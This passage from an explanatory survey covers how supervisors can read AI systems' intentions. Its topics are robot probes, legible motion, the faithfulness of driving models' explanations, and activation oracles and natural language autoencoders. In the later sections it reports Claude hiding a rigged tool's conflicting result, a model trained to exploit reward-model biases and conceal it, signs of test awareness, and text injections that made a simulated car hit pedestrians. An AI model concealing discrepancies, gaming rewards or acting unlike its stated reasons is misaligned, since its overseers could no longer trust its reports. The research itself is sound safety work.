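These forecasts are closer to what a supervisor needs than the name of a target. They are in units that people understand, and they can be checked against the simulator. But each covers only eight actions, or about 0.4 seconds, which is too short for a person to read the forecast and veto the movement. A program could stop any sequence predicted to knock a mug off the table, but only if someone had anticipated that event and trained a probe for it.

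The same experiments show again that being able to read a quantity from a policy's activations is different from being able to control it. Jeong and colleagues tried to bring the white mug closer to its plate by shifting the activations along the ordinary probe's direction. The mug typically ended up about 11 mm further away, but when they also accounted for how the policy converts activations into actions, it ended up about 12 mm closer. Larger changes of plan were harder to produce. Trying to steer the arm towards the yellow-and-white mug bent its path by a few centimetres, but it still headed for the white one.

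### Movements that show the goal

A designer can also change the robot's movement so that people can tell its goal. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable movement, which people expect when they already know the goal, from legible movement, which lets them work out the goal quickly. If two bottles stand side by side, a straight reach for the right-hand one is predictable, but for most of the way it could be heading for either. A reach that first swings out to the right is less predictable but makes the goal clear much sooner.

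Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, calculate how likely a watcher is to infer each goal. They assume that people expect efficient movement. Let V_G(Q) be the lowest cost of reaching goal G from point Q, where the cost might be the length of the path. After the hand has moved from its start S to Q,

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(V_G(S) − V_G(Q)),

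where P(G) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. Suppose both bottles start equally far away and seem equally likely. After a straight reach has begun, the remaining cost might be 7.0 for the right bottle and 7.2 for the left, which gives the right bottle a probability of 55%. After a swing to the right, the costs might be 6.8 and 8.3, which gives 82%.

The legibility of the whole movement is the average probability of the true goal, G*, with more weight on the early part:

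legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) can be the time remaining. With three moments instead of a continuous path, and invented probabilities for the later ones, the calculation looks like this:

| Moment | Weight | Straight reach | Curved reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 | 55% | 82% |
| Middle | 2 | 70% | 95% |
| Late | 1 | 95% | 99% |
| Legibility | | 0.67 | 0.89 |

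A planner starts with the most efficient path and adjusts it to raise this score. The exaggerated swing follows from the formula, so nobody has to program it.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea by asking people to stop a video as soon as they knew which object the hand was reaching for. On a score that rewarded early correct answers, legible movements averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73, while random guesses would have averaged 2.5. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) found that exaggerating the movement beyond a certain limit made people confused and less sure of the goal. The planner therefore has to keep the cost of the path below a maximum.

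An advantage of legible motion over a probe is that people watch what the arm does. They would see the grocery arm swing towards the ketchup, whatever its activations contained about milk. But the planner needs an explicit goal to make its movement clear, and the policies that Jiang and colleagues tested have no separate goal that a designer could put into the formula. The method also depends on the designer's honesty, since a planner given the wrong bottle as G* would move convincingly towards that bottle. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the same formula in a method that can generate movements ranging from ambiguous to clear.

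The method is harder to apply to machines with many actuators because its formula depends on what people consider efficient. For a dot on a screen, most people expected a straight line. For a robot with two jointed arms, people expected a straight reach no more than a curved one. When the researchers asked five people how this robot would move, each gave a different answer. One expected it to move one joint at a time, another to grasp the bottle from above, and a third to push against the other bottle for support. People could disagree even more about a humanoid with dozens of joints, and the robot may need the same joints for balance that the planner would use for a signal. The voltages in a fusion reactor's coils produce no movement that a person could watch.

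Legible motion also works best with a few goals that the watcher already has in mind. If three bottles stand in a row, swinging the arm to either side makes the middle one seem a less likely target, so the clearest path to it is the ordinary straight one. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) extends the method from a robot's goal to its beliefs. A robot that helps a person steer moves in a way that shows which goal it has inferred for them. It shows how confident it is by how much control it takes. This reports part of the robot's world model, but it covers only the choice between possible goals. In the latch example, a gripper's motion could make it obvious that it was about to hang the case on the rail without showing whether the latch was jammed.

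## A self-driving model that states its reasons

Developers can also train a policy to write an explanation before it acts. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models do this for driving. Like the robot-arm policies, they are vision-language-action models. They use camera images and the car's recent movements to produce a short explanation and a planned path. The explanation might be that the car will move slightly to the right because a stopped truck blocks the left side of its lane. The path in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) is 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair sets the car's acceleration and how sharply it turns.

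A supervisor can plot the path on a map and see where the car will go, which is much easier than working out what a humanoid's joint angles will do. But the plot doesn't show which facts the model relied on, or whether it noticed the truck. NVIDIA intends the explanation to provide that information.

The vocabulary comes from labels that people and language models wrote for recordings of human driving. They looked for possible causes in two seconds of video, checked the next six seconds to see what the driver did, and wrote a sentence linking the two. The model therefore learned to give the reasons an observer would give for a human driver's actions. The labels contain no information about the model's own computation.

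### Useful reasons and faithful ones

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that is faithful. A stated reason is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action.

Alpamayo's reasoning improves its performance. For each difficult recording, NVIDIA measured the distance between the path the driver took and the closest of six predicted paths. This distance averaged 0.99 metres for a model that produced only paths and 0.87 metres for one that also wrote explanations. In simulation, the share of drives that left the road fell from 17% to 11%.

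These gains do not show that the car acts on its explanations. Training on sentences about roadworks might teach the network to notice roadworks even if the sentence it writes never affects the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that Alpamayo's path planner uses the processed images as well as the text, so it can bypass the explanation.

Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 driving scenes to find out whether its explanations and driving improve together. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many outputs and learns from a score for each. An annotator judged whether the two versions' explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the camera image. The researchers then checked which version's path was closer to the recorded one.

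The later version's sideways accuracy improved most reliably when its explanation was also better. But it often improved when neither explanation fitted the scene, and even when the earlier explanation was better, so better driving is not a reliable sign of a better explanation. The comparison cannot show whether any explanation influenced the path, and the 200 scenes are split into six groups that average only about 33 scenes each.

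### The only route to the action

Foutter and colleagues also trained their own planner, which writes its explanation in steps. It describes the scene (z₁), justifies what it is about to do (z₂), and picks manoeuvres (z₃) from a fixed list, such as "yield" for speed and "lane keeping" for direction. It then outputs a trajectory (a) of 24 positions over six seconds.

By their definition, the explanation is faithful if these steps are the only route by which the camera image (o) affects the trajectory. To test this, someone would overwrite one step and see whether everything after it changed accordingly. If they replaced the justification with a new one, z′₂, a faithful planner would satisfy

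p(a | do(z₂ = z′₂), o, z₁) = Σ p(z₃ | z′₂) × p(a | z₃),

where "do" means that someone has imposed the new justification, and the sum covers all possible manoeuvres. The image does not appear on the right-hand side. Suppose the new justification leads the planner to choose "stop" 80% of the time and "yield" 20%, and it brakes hard in 95% of stops and 50% of yields. It should then brake hard 86% of the time (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5), even if the image shows an empty road.

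No practical planner could meet this definition exactly. "Lane keeping" does not specify how the road bends, so the planner has to use the image again to steer. The planner that Foutter and colleagues trained can do this. A workable standard would let the planner take such details from the image but require its choice of manoeuvre to depend on the explanation.

### Five checks on a written explanation

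Foutter and colleagues consider overwriting steps impractical as a training method, so they check whether the parts of an explanation agree. Their example is a fallen tree that blocks the car's lane. The next lane is clear and the line between them is dashed, so the car may change lanes. Each check could fail in this way:

| Parts compared | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Image and scene description | The description mentions a tree, but the road is clear |
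| Scene description and justification | The justification relies on a cyclist who is not in the description |
| Justification and manoeuvre | The justification supports changing lanes, but the planner picks "stop" |
| Manoeuvre and trajectory | The planner picks "lane change left" but stays in its lane |
| Justification and trajectory | The justification is to slow down, but the car speeds up |

An explanation passes only if all five pairs agree. Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful planner's explanations always pass if the judge makes no mistakes. Each step comes from the one before it, so the earlier step should support everything in it. The proof assumes that a step which causes the next one also gives a sensible reason for it. For example, a planner that braked whenever it wrote "speed up" would be acting on its words, but its explanations would fail.

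An explanation can pass all five comparisons without being faithful. A planner could work out the trajectory directly from the image and write an explanation to match, in which case the explanation would have no influence on the car.

### Removing the tree

One way to test the explanation is to edit the tree out of the image and run the planner again. If the tree was the reason for changing lanes, the car should now go straight and the explanation should no longer mention a tree. If the explanation changes but the car still changes lanes, something other than the stated reason is controlling it.

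But even when both change, the explanation may not be controlling the car. That requires another test, in which the tree stays in the image and someone rewrites the explanation:

| Test | Car that acts on its explanation | Car that acts on the image and writes a matching explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | Mentions the tree, changes lanes | Mentions the tree, changes lanes |
| Tree removed from image | Mentions a clear road, goes straight | Mentions a clear road, goes straight |
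| Tree kept, explanation rewritten to "the road is clear" | Goes straight into the tree | Changes lanes |

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) ran both tests on Alpamayo. The researchers took real driving footage and removed objects that the model had given as reasons, such as trucks and barriers. The new explanations never treated a removed object as still there, but the new path did not always match the new explanation. In one scene, the stated manoeuvre changed from moving right to moving left while the path stayed about the same.

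Changing the decision in the text while leaving the images alone moved Alpamayo 1.5's path by an average of 0.64 metres more than a harmless rewording did. Blanking the cameras moved the path by 3.28 metres. The words therefore influence this model, but much less than the images do.

Manalu and colleagues also checked unedited explanations that gave a direction, left or right. Alpamayo 1.5's path ended on the stated side in only 71 of 155 scenes. This count probably understates the explanations' accuracy, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right of where it started.

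An explanation can also match the driving without causing it. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a model called ORION, whose stated intentions agreed with its changes of speed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. Replacing its explanations with one it had written while braking shortened the distance it planned to cover in three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words had almost the same effect, and repeating the word "depicts" shortened the distance by 0.85 metres, so ORION was reacting to patterns in the text rather than to its meaning.

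Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of inserted text in the same simulator. It planned to travel less far when the text mentioned a pedestrian or a car, and further when the text included an instruction to accelerate. This made the case in the last row of the table dangerous. When the researchers kept inserting claims that the road was clear, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three out of four, though it always stopped for a parked car that blocked the lane. Without the inserted text, it stopped for all three obstacles in every trial. The simulated images differ from Alpamayo's training footage, which probably made it rely more on the text than it would on a real road.

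### Training with Pinocchio

Foutter and colleagues built a critic called Pinocchio to reward explanations that pass the five checks. They collected 40,000 explanations with their images and trajectories. A quarter came from labelled recordings and a quarter from the planner. In another quarter, they replaced one part with the same part of a different record, and in the rest they used Google's Gemini model to insert a contradiction. They then used Gemini to label whether each record passed each of the five checks. Four people also judged a sample of 100 records, and Gemini's labels matched the majority judgment in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check.

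Pinocchio is a smaller model that learned to reproduce Gemini's verdicts. For each check, it estimates the probability that the two parts agree. The planner's reward includes the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. With five probabilities of 0.9, the sum is −0.5. If one drops to 0.01, the sum falls to −5.0, so one blatant contradiction outweighs four good results.

The researchers trained several versions of their planner on American recordings and tested them on about 20,000 German scenes. All the versions started from the one in the first row, which had only imitated labelled examples:

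| Further training rewarded | Average path error | Passed all five checks | Description fits image | Trajectory fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no further training) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Accurate paths | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Similarity to a reference explanation and path | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Accurate paths and Pinocchio's approval | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

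Foutter and colleagues report these results as improvements in faithfulness of 4% over the version trained on reference explanations and 18% over the one trained only for accurate paths. Both figures are percentage points. These gains mean that training with Pinocchio produced more explanations whose parts agree, though its paths were about 15 centimetres less accurate than those of the most accurate version in the table.

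The model improved on the version trained on reference explanations because its words matched its movement more closely. But its descriptions of the scene became less reliable, and nearly a third did not fit the image. A supervisor who wants to know what is on the road would prefer the version trained on reference explanations.

Gemini also judged the final test, so the planner may partly have learned to satisfy Gemini's standards. Gemini was told to pass vague justifications that made no specific claim about the car's movement. The planner could therefore score better by making fewer such claims.

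### Adding a hazard

To test the model in unusual situations, Foutter and colleagues had Gemini add a hazard, such as a fire, a fallen cyclist or a vehicle driving the wrong way, to 66 of the German scenes. This reverses the fallen-tree test, since the explanation and the trajectory should both change when the hazard appears. Gemini judged whether each had changed appropriately and whether the two changes were consistent with each other.

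The planner trained with Pinocchio met the combined standard in 7.6% of scenes, versus 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The reported 1.6-fold gain amounts to five scenes compared with about three. The two models also differ in design and training, so even a larger gap would not show that Pinocchio caused it. Versions of the planner trained without Pinocchio scored 4.5%, or three scenes.

When the two were scored separately, the trajectory responded properly to the hazard in 21 scenes, but the explanation identified the hazard and stated a sensible response in only 12. So in at least nine scenes, the car reacted suitably without an adequate explanation. Some of these reactions may be chance changes of path, but they are what one would expect if the image affected the path directly.

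### Honest explanations or tidier ones

Suppose a planner writes that it will slow down and then speeds up. Training can remove the contradiction by making the car slow down or by changing the words to "speed up", and Pinocchio rewards both equally. If the recorded driver sped up, changing the words scores better overall because the planned path still matches the driver's. The Alignment Research Center's proposal to penalise inconsistent answers had a similar weakness, since a bad reporter could adjust its answers until they agreed.

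A self-driving model's explanations can earn higher grades while matching the car's behaviour less well. When NVIDIA rewarded only the quality of Alpamayo-R1's explanations, their average grade rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but their agreement with the planned path fell from 0.62 to 0.53. Adding a reward for agreement raised agreement to 0.85.

Some evidence suggests that such a reward also makes the text affect the model more. Nguyen and colleagues found that inserted text affected Alpamayo 1.5 three to five times as strongly as the released version of R1. Of the two, only Alpamayo 1.5 had reinforcement learning to align its words and actions, but it also had more training data and a stronger underlying model, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

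Foutter and colleagues tried a reward closer to their definition of faithfulness. The reward was higher when a trajectory was more probable given the planner's own explanation than given explanations of other manoeuvres. The resulting planner passed all five checks in 43.9% of scenes, hardly more often than the version trained only for accurate paths. Making a trajectory depend on the explanation evidently does not ensure that the explanation describes it correctly.

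Foutter and colleagues accept that a planner can pass every consistency check without using its explanation to choose its actions. They still want developers to reward consistency during training, because they think trustworthy robots need faithful reasoning, which requires consistency. Their argument justifies rejecting explanations that fail the checks, but not trusting those that pass. NVIDIA says the explanations from a newer model, Alpamayo 2 Super, give insight into why it made a decision. But the reasoning scores NVIDIA reports measure how well the model's outputs match reference labels, not whether the car acts on its explanations.

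## Turning a language model's internal state into text

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers have relied on that text to spot bad behaviour. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to what the most capable models are doing. Researchers have built systems that instead read a model's activations and describe them in English. In their experiments, the actions are the words the model writes and the software tools it calls. The hidden facts are things the model represents but does not write down, such as a secret word or the reason for an answer. The reporter is a second language model.

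### Asking about activations

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made one by training a copy of the target, the model under study. The oracle's prompt contains the activations' layer number, a placeholder for each activation, and an ordinary question, such as whether a film review is positive.

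The oracle processes this prompt normally through its first two layers. At each placeholder, a program then adds one of the target's activations to the oracle's own:

h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's activation, v is the target's, and the bars stand for length. Suppose h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (0, 20), with length 20. The program shrinks v to h's length, giving (0, 5), and adds it to h to get (3, 9). The oracle therefore receives the direction of the target's activation at a size that its later layers can handle. Those layers process the sum like any other activation, and the oracle writes its answer.

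Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about an instruction the target had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text. In others, the oracle was given activations from a passage and had to produce up to 20 of the tokens before or after it. The researchers always knew the right answer because it came from text they had.

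They then asked about facts that appeared nowhere in the text. One test used 20 copies of the model Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best other tool for reading a model's internals. Another target model received a coded instruction and followed it without revealing it. The oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best other tool.

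Karvonen and colleagues also taught several models facts about 100 invented people, such as a favourite food. They then gave each model only a person's name and asked that model's oracle for the facts. The oracles answered correctly about 14% of the time for three openly available models and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5.

An oracle that only reconstructed the prompt would have failed these tests. Even so, most of the secret words and personal facts the oracles gave were wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle often answers even when it has little evidence. In one of three secret-keeping tests, having the target complete a sentence beginning "The secret is" worked better than using an oracle, and it requires no access to activations.

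### Text that has to rebuild the activation

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, and it reports only what people ask about. In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a method without either limit (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The method trains two copies of the target model together. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in its prompt where a word would normally go, and writes four or five short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, predicts the original activation from those passages alone.

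The two copies succeed if the activation survives the round trip. Let h be the activation, z the text, R(z) the reconstruction and m the average activation. Training minimises the loss, and the researchers report the share of the variance that the reconstruction recovers:

loss = average of |h − R(z)|²

share recovered = 1 − loss / (average of |h − m|²)

Suppose guessing m every time gives an average squared error of 0.50, and the reconstructor reduces it to 0.15. The share recovered is then 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7.

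The reconstructor learns by regression, which adjusts its weights to bring R(z) closer to h. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation and receives a higher reward for those that lead to better reconstructions.

The process cannot start with untrained copies, because a verbaliser that has never received an activation in place of a word writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages that broke off partway and asked it to list the features a language model would use to predict what came next. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the lists. This warm start recovered about 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and the joint training raised that to between 0.6 and 0.8.

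The verbaliser takes its vocabulary from Claude's summaries. Claude wrote them from the passages without seeing any activations, so the warm start teaches the verbaliser to report what an informed reader would infer from the text, much as a human simulator does. Only the joint training rewards the verbaliser for reporting anything else the activation contains.

### Why the text need not be true

The loss compares two lists of numbers and does not measure whether the text between them is true or even readable. Suppose a verbaliser swapped the words "safe" and "stolen" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back before reading. The reconstructions would be just as good, but a person would read that a stolen diamond was safe. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that any consistent change of this kind leaves every reconstruction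 score the same. A high score therefore cannot guarantee that people will learn the truth from the text.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that, even without a code, a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still describe it wrongly, just as the nickname "Tiny" can pick out the tallest man in a village.

The warm start and a penalty for drifting too far from its style keep the text readable. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the share recovered went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code in the finished versions by paraphrasing the text, changing the order of its points or translating it into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

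A description can use words in their ordinary sense and still be false. Denamganaï describes an experiment by Zhang and Turner, who began one verbaliser's training on implausible descriptions. After full training, it recovered 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for a standard verbaliser. An automated judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one, so training for reconstruction had done little to correct the implausible descriptions it started with.

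In five tests where they could predict what the activation should contain, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations became more informative as reconstruction improved. Some gains were small. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

### From rabbit to mouse

The researchers also tested the explanations by editing them. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". The model usually ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbaliser's text already mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

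In that text, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and the edited text into two activations. Subtracting the first from the second gives a direction, Δ, that represents the edit. They added this to the model's real activation at the line break:

new activation = h + α × |h| × Δ / |Δ|

The number α sets the strength of the push. When the push was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". One result was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense. Replacing the activation completely with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

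The experiment shows that the reconstructor can turn the edited words into a change that affects what the model writes. But the edited text contains the word "mouse", so the change may have made that word more likely anywhere, whether or not the model had planned a rhyme. To avoid this problem, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a second test. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. After they edited the explanation to say that even numbers were penalized, the model gave odd numbers much more often, even though the edit mentioned no particular number.

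The researchers conclude that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the model responded to the edit as it would to a new sentence in its prompt. On their account, the activation affects the choice but could represent the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs instead of a belief. The result was also fragile, since the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

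### A rigged tool and a hidden motive

In one safety test, a user gave Opus 4.6 a sum and asked it to work out the answer with a tool that runs code. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. A supervisor who saw only the reply would have thought the tool had returned 491.

The verbaliser's text suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that answer. The text mentioned deception only when the model wrote the number, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. They checked this account with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the sum, and it influenced the reply more than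 the tool's result did. This supports the claim that the model worked out the answer early, but it does not show whether the model meant to mislead anyone.

The checks are weaker when a report describes a suspicion, because nobody can observe the suspicion directly. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explanations showed signs that Claude recognised a test in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. To check the explanations indirectly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made some test prompts more realistic, and in other runs pushed the model's activations towards or away from awareness of testing. The explanations generally changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing artificial-looking prompts would have changed in the same way, even if the model had no view on whether it was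 being tested.

In Anthropic's auditing benchmark, an automated auditor has to find the single motive behind a model's odd behaviour, and the correct answer is already known. Researchers trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, on an invented study, supposedly from Oxford, that listed 52 biases of the models that score an AI's answers during training. The model learned to exploit many of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so.

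Auditors without access to the target's training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new tool and in less than 3% without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the auditor got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, and the explanation linked this to known biases in scoring models. No training text for the verbaliser or reconstructor mentioned the invented study, although both had started as copies of the target.

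An auditor who relied on this method would still miss the motive at least 85% of the time. The results also depended on the layer, since explanations from a later layer mentioned particular biases but not the idea that connected them. Auditors who could search the documents that had introduced the biases did well with search alone, and adding the new tool did not help.

### Which details to trust

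The explanations often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 verbaliser on ordinary text, then had another model extract the explanations' claims about that text and check each one. Claims about broad themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean royal history, for example, the verbaliser named a chronicle that the passage had not mentioned.

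Repetition is a useful sign that a claim is true. The researchers compared explanations from the last ten tokens of each text and found that true claims were more likely to recur. They also deleted claims one at a time and found that deleting a true claim usually made reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the results varied too much to show whether a particular claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, so more training of this kind may not reduce it.

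Readers can catch these errors by checking the original text, but they cannot check claims about the model's reasoning this way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise looking for recurring themes and confirming them with other methods. For example, a report that something is wrong with the camera might be reliable even if the claim that a screen is covering camera 2 is not. The tool is therefore more useful to a supervisor for choosing what to investigate than for deciding whether to approve a plan.

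### Readers that learn not to read

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model people want to investigate can backfire. They fine-tuned copies of the model Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", then trained an oracle on each copy's activations.

For copies that gave hints and had trained only on the word game, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on copies with a different hidden word were right 71% of the time, and those trained on copies with the same word were right only 35% of the time. When a copy hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", while the "moon" oracle did the reverse. The differences between oracles were smaller for copies that refused to discuss their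 hidden word, which were harder for every oracle to read.

A probe could still identify the word from the failing oracle's activations, so the information was present in the oracle but missing from its answer. The oracle may have learned to ignore the hidden word's trace because the trace was in every training example and so never helped to distinguish one right answer from another. Bersia and Gaintseva did not establish the exact cause, but they found that undoing the oracle's training in layers 18 to 23 made the right word more likely again.

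The simplest remedy is to use the oracle trained on the original model, if someone kept a version from before the model acquired its secret. Blind spots are also not inevitable, since the verbaliser in Anthropic's auditing benchmark started as a copy of the misaligned model and still produced text that revealed the hidden motive.

### How sure the reader is

A supervisor also needs to know how much to trust an answer. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested four oracles on 20 secret words, with 6,000 samples for each method. The oracles' stated confidence, from 0 to 100, was almost useless. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote 100 nearly every time, although only 22% of its answers were right.

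Two other methods worked much better. In one, the researchers asked the same question 20 times, with some randomness, and used the share of samples that gave the most common answer as the confidence. In the other, they supplied the 20 possible words and measured how much probability the oracle gave to each. The last three columns of the table show the AUROC, here the chance that a right answer receives a higher confidence than a wrong one:

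| Oracle | Right, free answer | Right, chosen from list | AUROC: stated confidence | AUROC: agreement of 20 samples | AUROC: list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The list helps because general words such as "secret" and "password" otherwise compete with the right answer. In one example, the hidden word was "blue". The oracle gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 100%, but its 20 samples agreed only 10% of the time.

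A supervisor with a narrow question can often write the list. For the latch in the earlier example, it would be "caught" and "jammed open". An auditor looking for an unknown motive cannot do this and would have to rely on agreement between samples, which requires 20 answers instead of one. Agreement would not reveal a mistake that the oracle made every time.

### The right conversation, the wrong account

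Denamganaï tested whether people could use the explanations to tell true statements from false ones. He used released verbalisers for two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B, and about 95 real conversations for each. A language model wrote short, true accounts of each conversation, then up to eight false versions of each account that changed one or two claims, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". Another model, the judge, read the verbaliser's explanation and picked the account that the explanation supported.

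A judge can sometimes spot the true account from its wording alone. To allow for this, Denamganaï also gave the judge an explanation from the wrong conversation. For Qwen, the judge ranked the true account above a false one 56.3% of the time with the wrong explanation and 61.5% with the right one. The right explanation therefore closed 12% of the gap between the judge's starting point and a perfect score:

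(0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563) = 0.12

For Gemma, it closed 26% of the gap. When the judge read the conversation itself, it closed almost the whole gap for both models. The explanations were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from. With Qwen's explanations, the judge ranked the account of the right conversation above the account of another about 86% of the time. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument that a text can identify an activation without describing it correctly.

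A second experiment was about whether a hint caused a model's answer, which people cannot tell from the conversation alone. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question. If someone adds a hint that the answer is D and the model switches to D, the hint caused the answer. If the hint points to B and the model still answers B, it did not. Both transcripts contain a hint followed by the answer it suggested, so only the run without the hint distinguishes them.

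| | Hint changes the answer | Hint changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without a hint | B | B |
| Hint | D | B |
| Answer with the hint | D | B |
| True account | The hint caused the answer | The model would have answered B anyway |

A probe on the activations could partly separate the two cases, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.87 depending on the model and question set. But none of the 465 explanations for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. After Denamganaï excluded cases that a judge could solve by knowing the right answers, no reader of the explanations closed more than 8% of the gap. A supervisor would have learned more from a probe trained to separate the two cases than from the explanations.

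These results cover two fairly small models and one position in each text. Denamganaï also tested an activation oracle on Gemma. The oracle did no better on the hints, but he gave it only the general request "Describe this text," so the result is little evidence of how well oracles answer direct questions about a hint.

Other experiments show that verbalisers can do more than summarise the input text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied an unchanged verbaliser to three copies of a model that each hid a different word. The verbaliser gave three different answers even though the copies processed the same text, so the differences must have come from the activations.

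Researchers can also remove much of what the text contributes to a model's activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of copies that each hid a word, then had a verbaliser describe the differences. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the copies, and further training on such differences improved the results for copies left out of that training. Like the remedy for blind spots, the method needs a comparison model without the secret.

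A different approach checks each suggestion against the activation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) has a model propose concepts, such as "black hole", then works out an activation for each one and compares it with the original. On sentences whose completion depended on an unstated concept, the better of two versions ranked that concept in its top ten in 54.5% of cases, compared with 21.7% for an earlier method. Adding the right concept to the candidates raised the success rate to between 80% and 99%, depending on the model and version. The check therefore works well when the right concept is among the candidates, much as an oracle does when given a list of possible answers.

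### What a trial on a robot would require

All these experiments used language models that work with text. None tested the readers on a robot policy or a controller with many actuators, where the report would have to describe physical facts such as whether a latch is closed.

Such a trial would need a record of those facts that does not depend on the policy or its cameras. A simulator can supply one, as it did for the probes of robot arms, or engineers can inspect the latch after each run. The runs should come in pairs with the same picture and commands, with the latch working in one run and jammed in the other. The policy would also need evidence of the difference that the supervisor's screen does not show, such as a force reading. A reader that merely described the scene would then give the same answer for both runs and be wrong about one.

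The researchers should also train a probe for the latch. If the probe can tell the two runs apart and the reader cannot, the policy represents the jam and the reader has failed to report it. If neither can, the policy may never have detected the jam. The researchers could also give the reader activations from an unrelated run to measure how often it would be right by chance.

The researchers could check a reported reason by removing it and running the policy again, as in the driving tests. For example, if the reader reports that the gripper stayed closed because the latch was jammed, they would repeat the run with a working latch. This comparison is much easier in a simulator than on a physical robot, because a simulator can restart from exactly the same position.

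Building the reader could be harder than testing it. Policies such as OpenVLA were built from models that already used language, so a copy might learn to describe its own activations. The network that controls the TCV plasma cannot produce language, so engineers would have to connect a language model to its activations and train that model on descriptions written from simulator records. The first reports would therefore be limited to facts that somebody had chosen to record.

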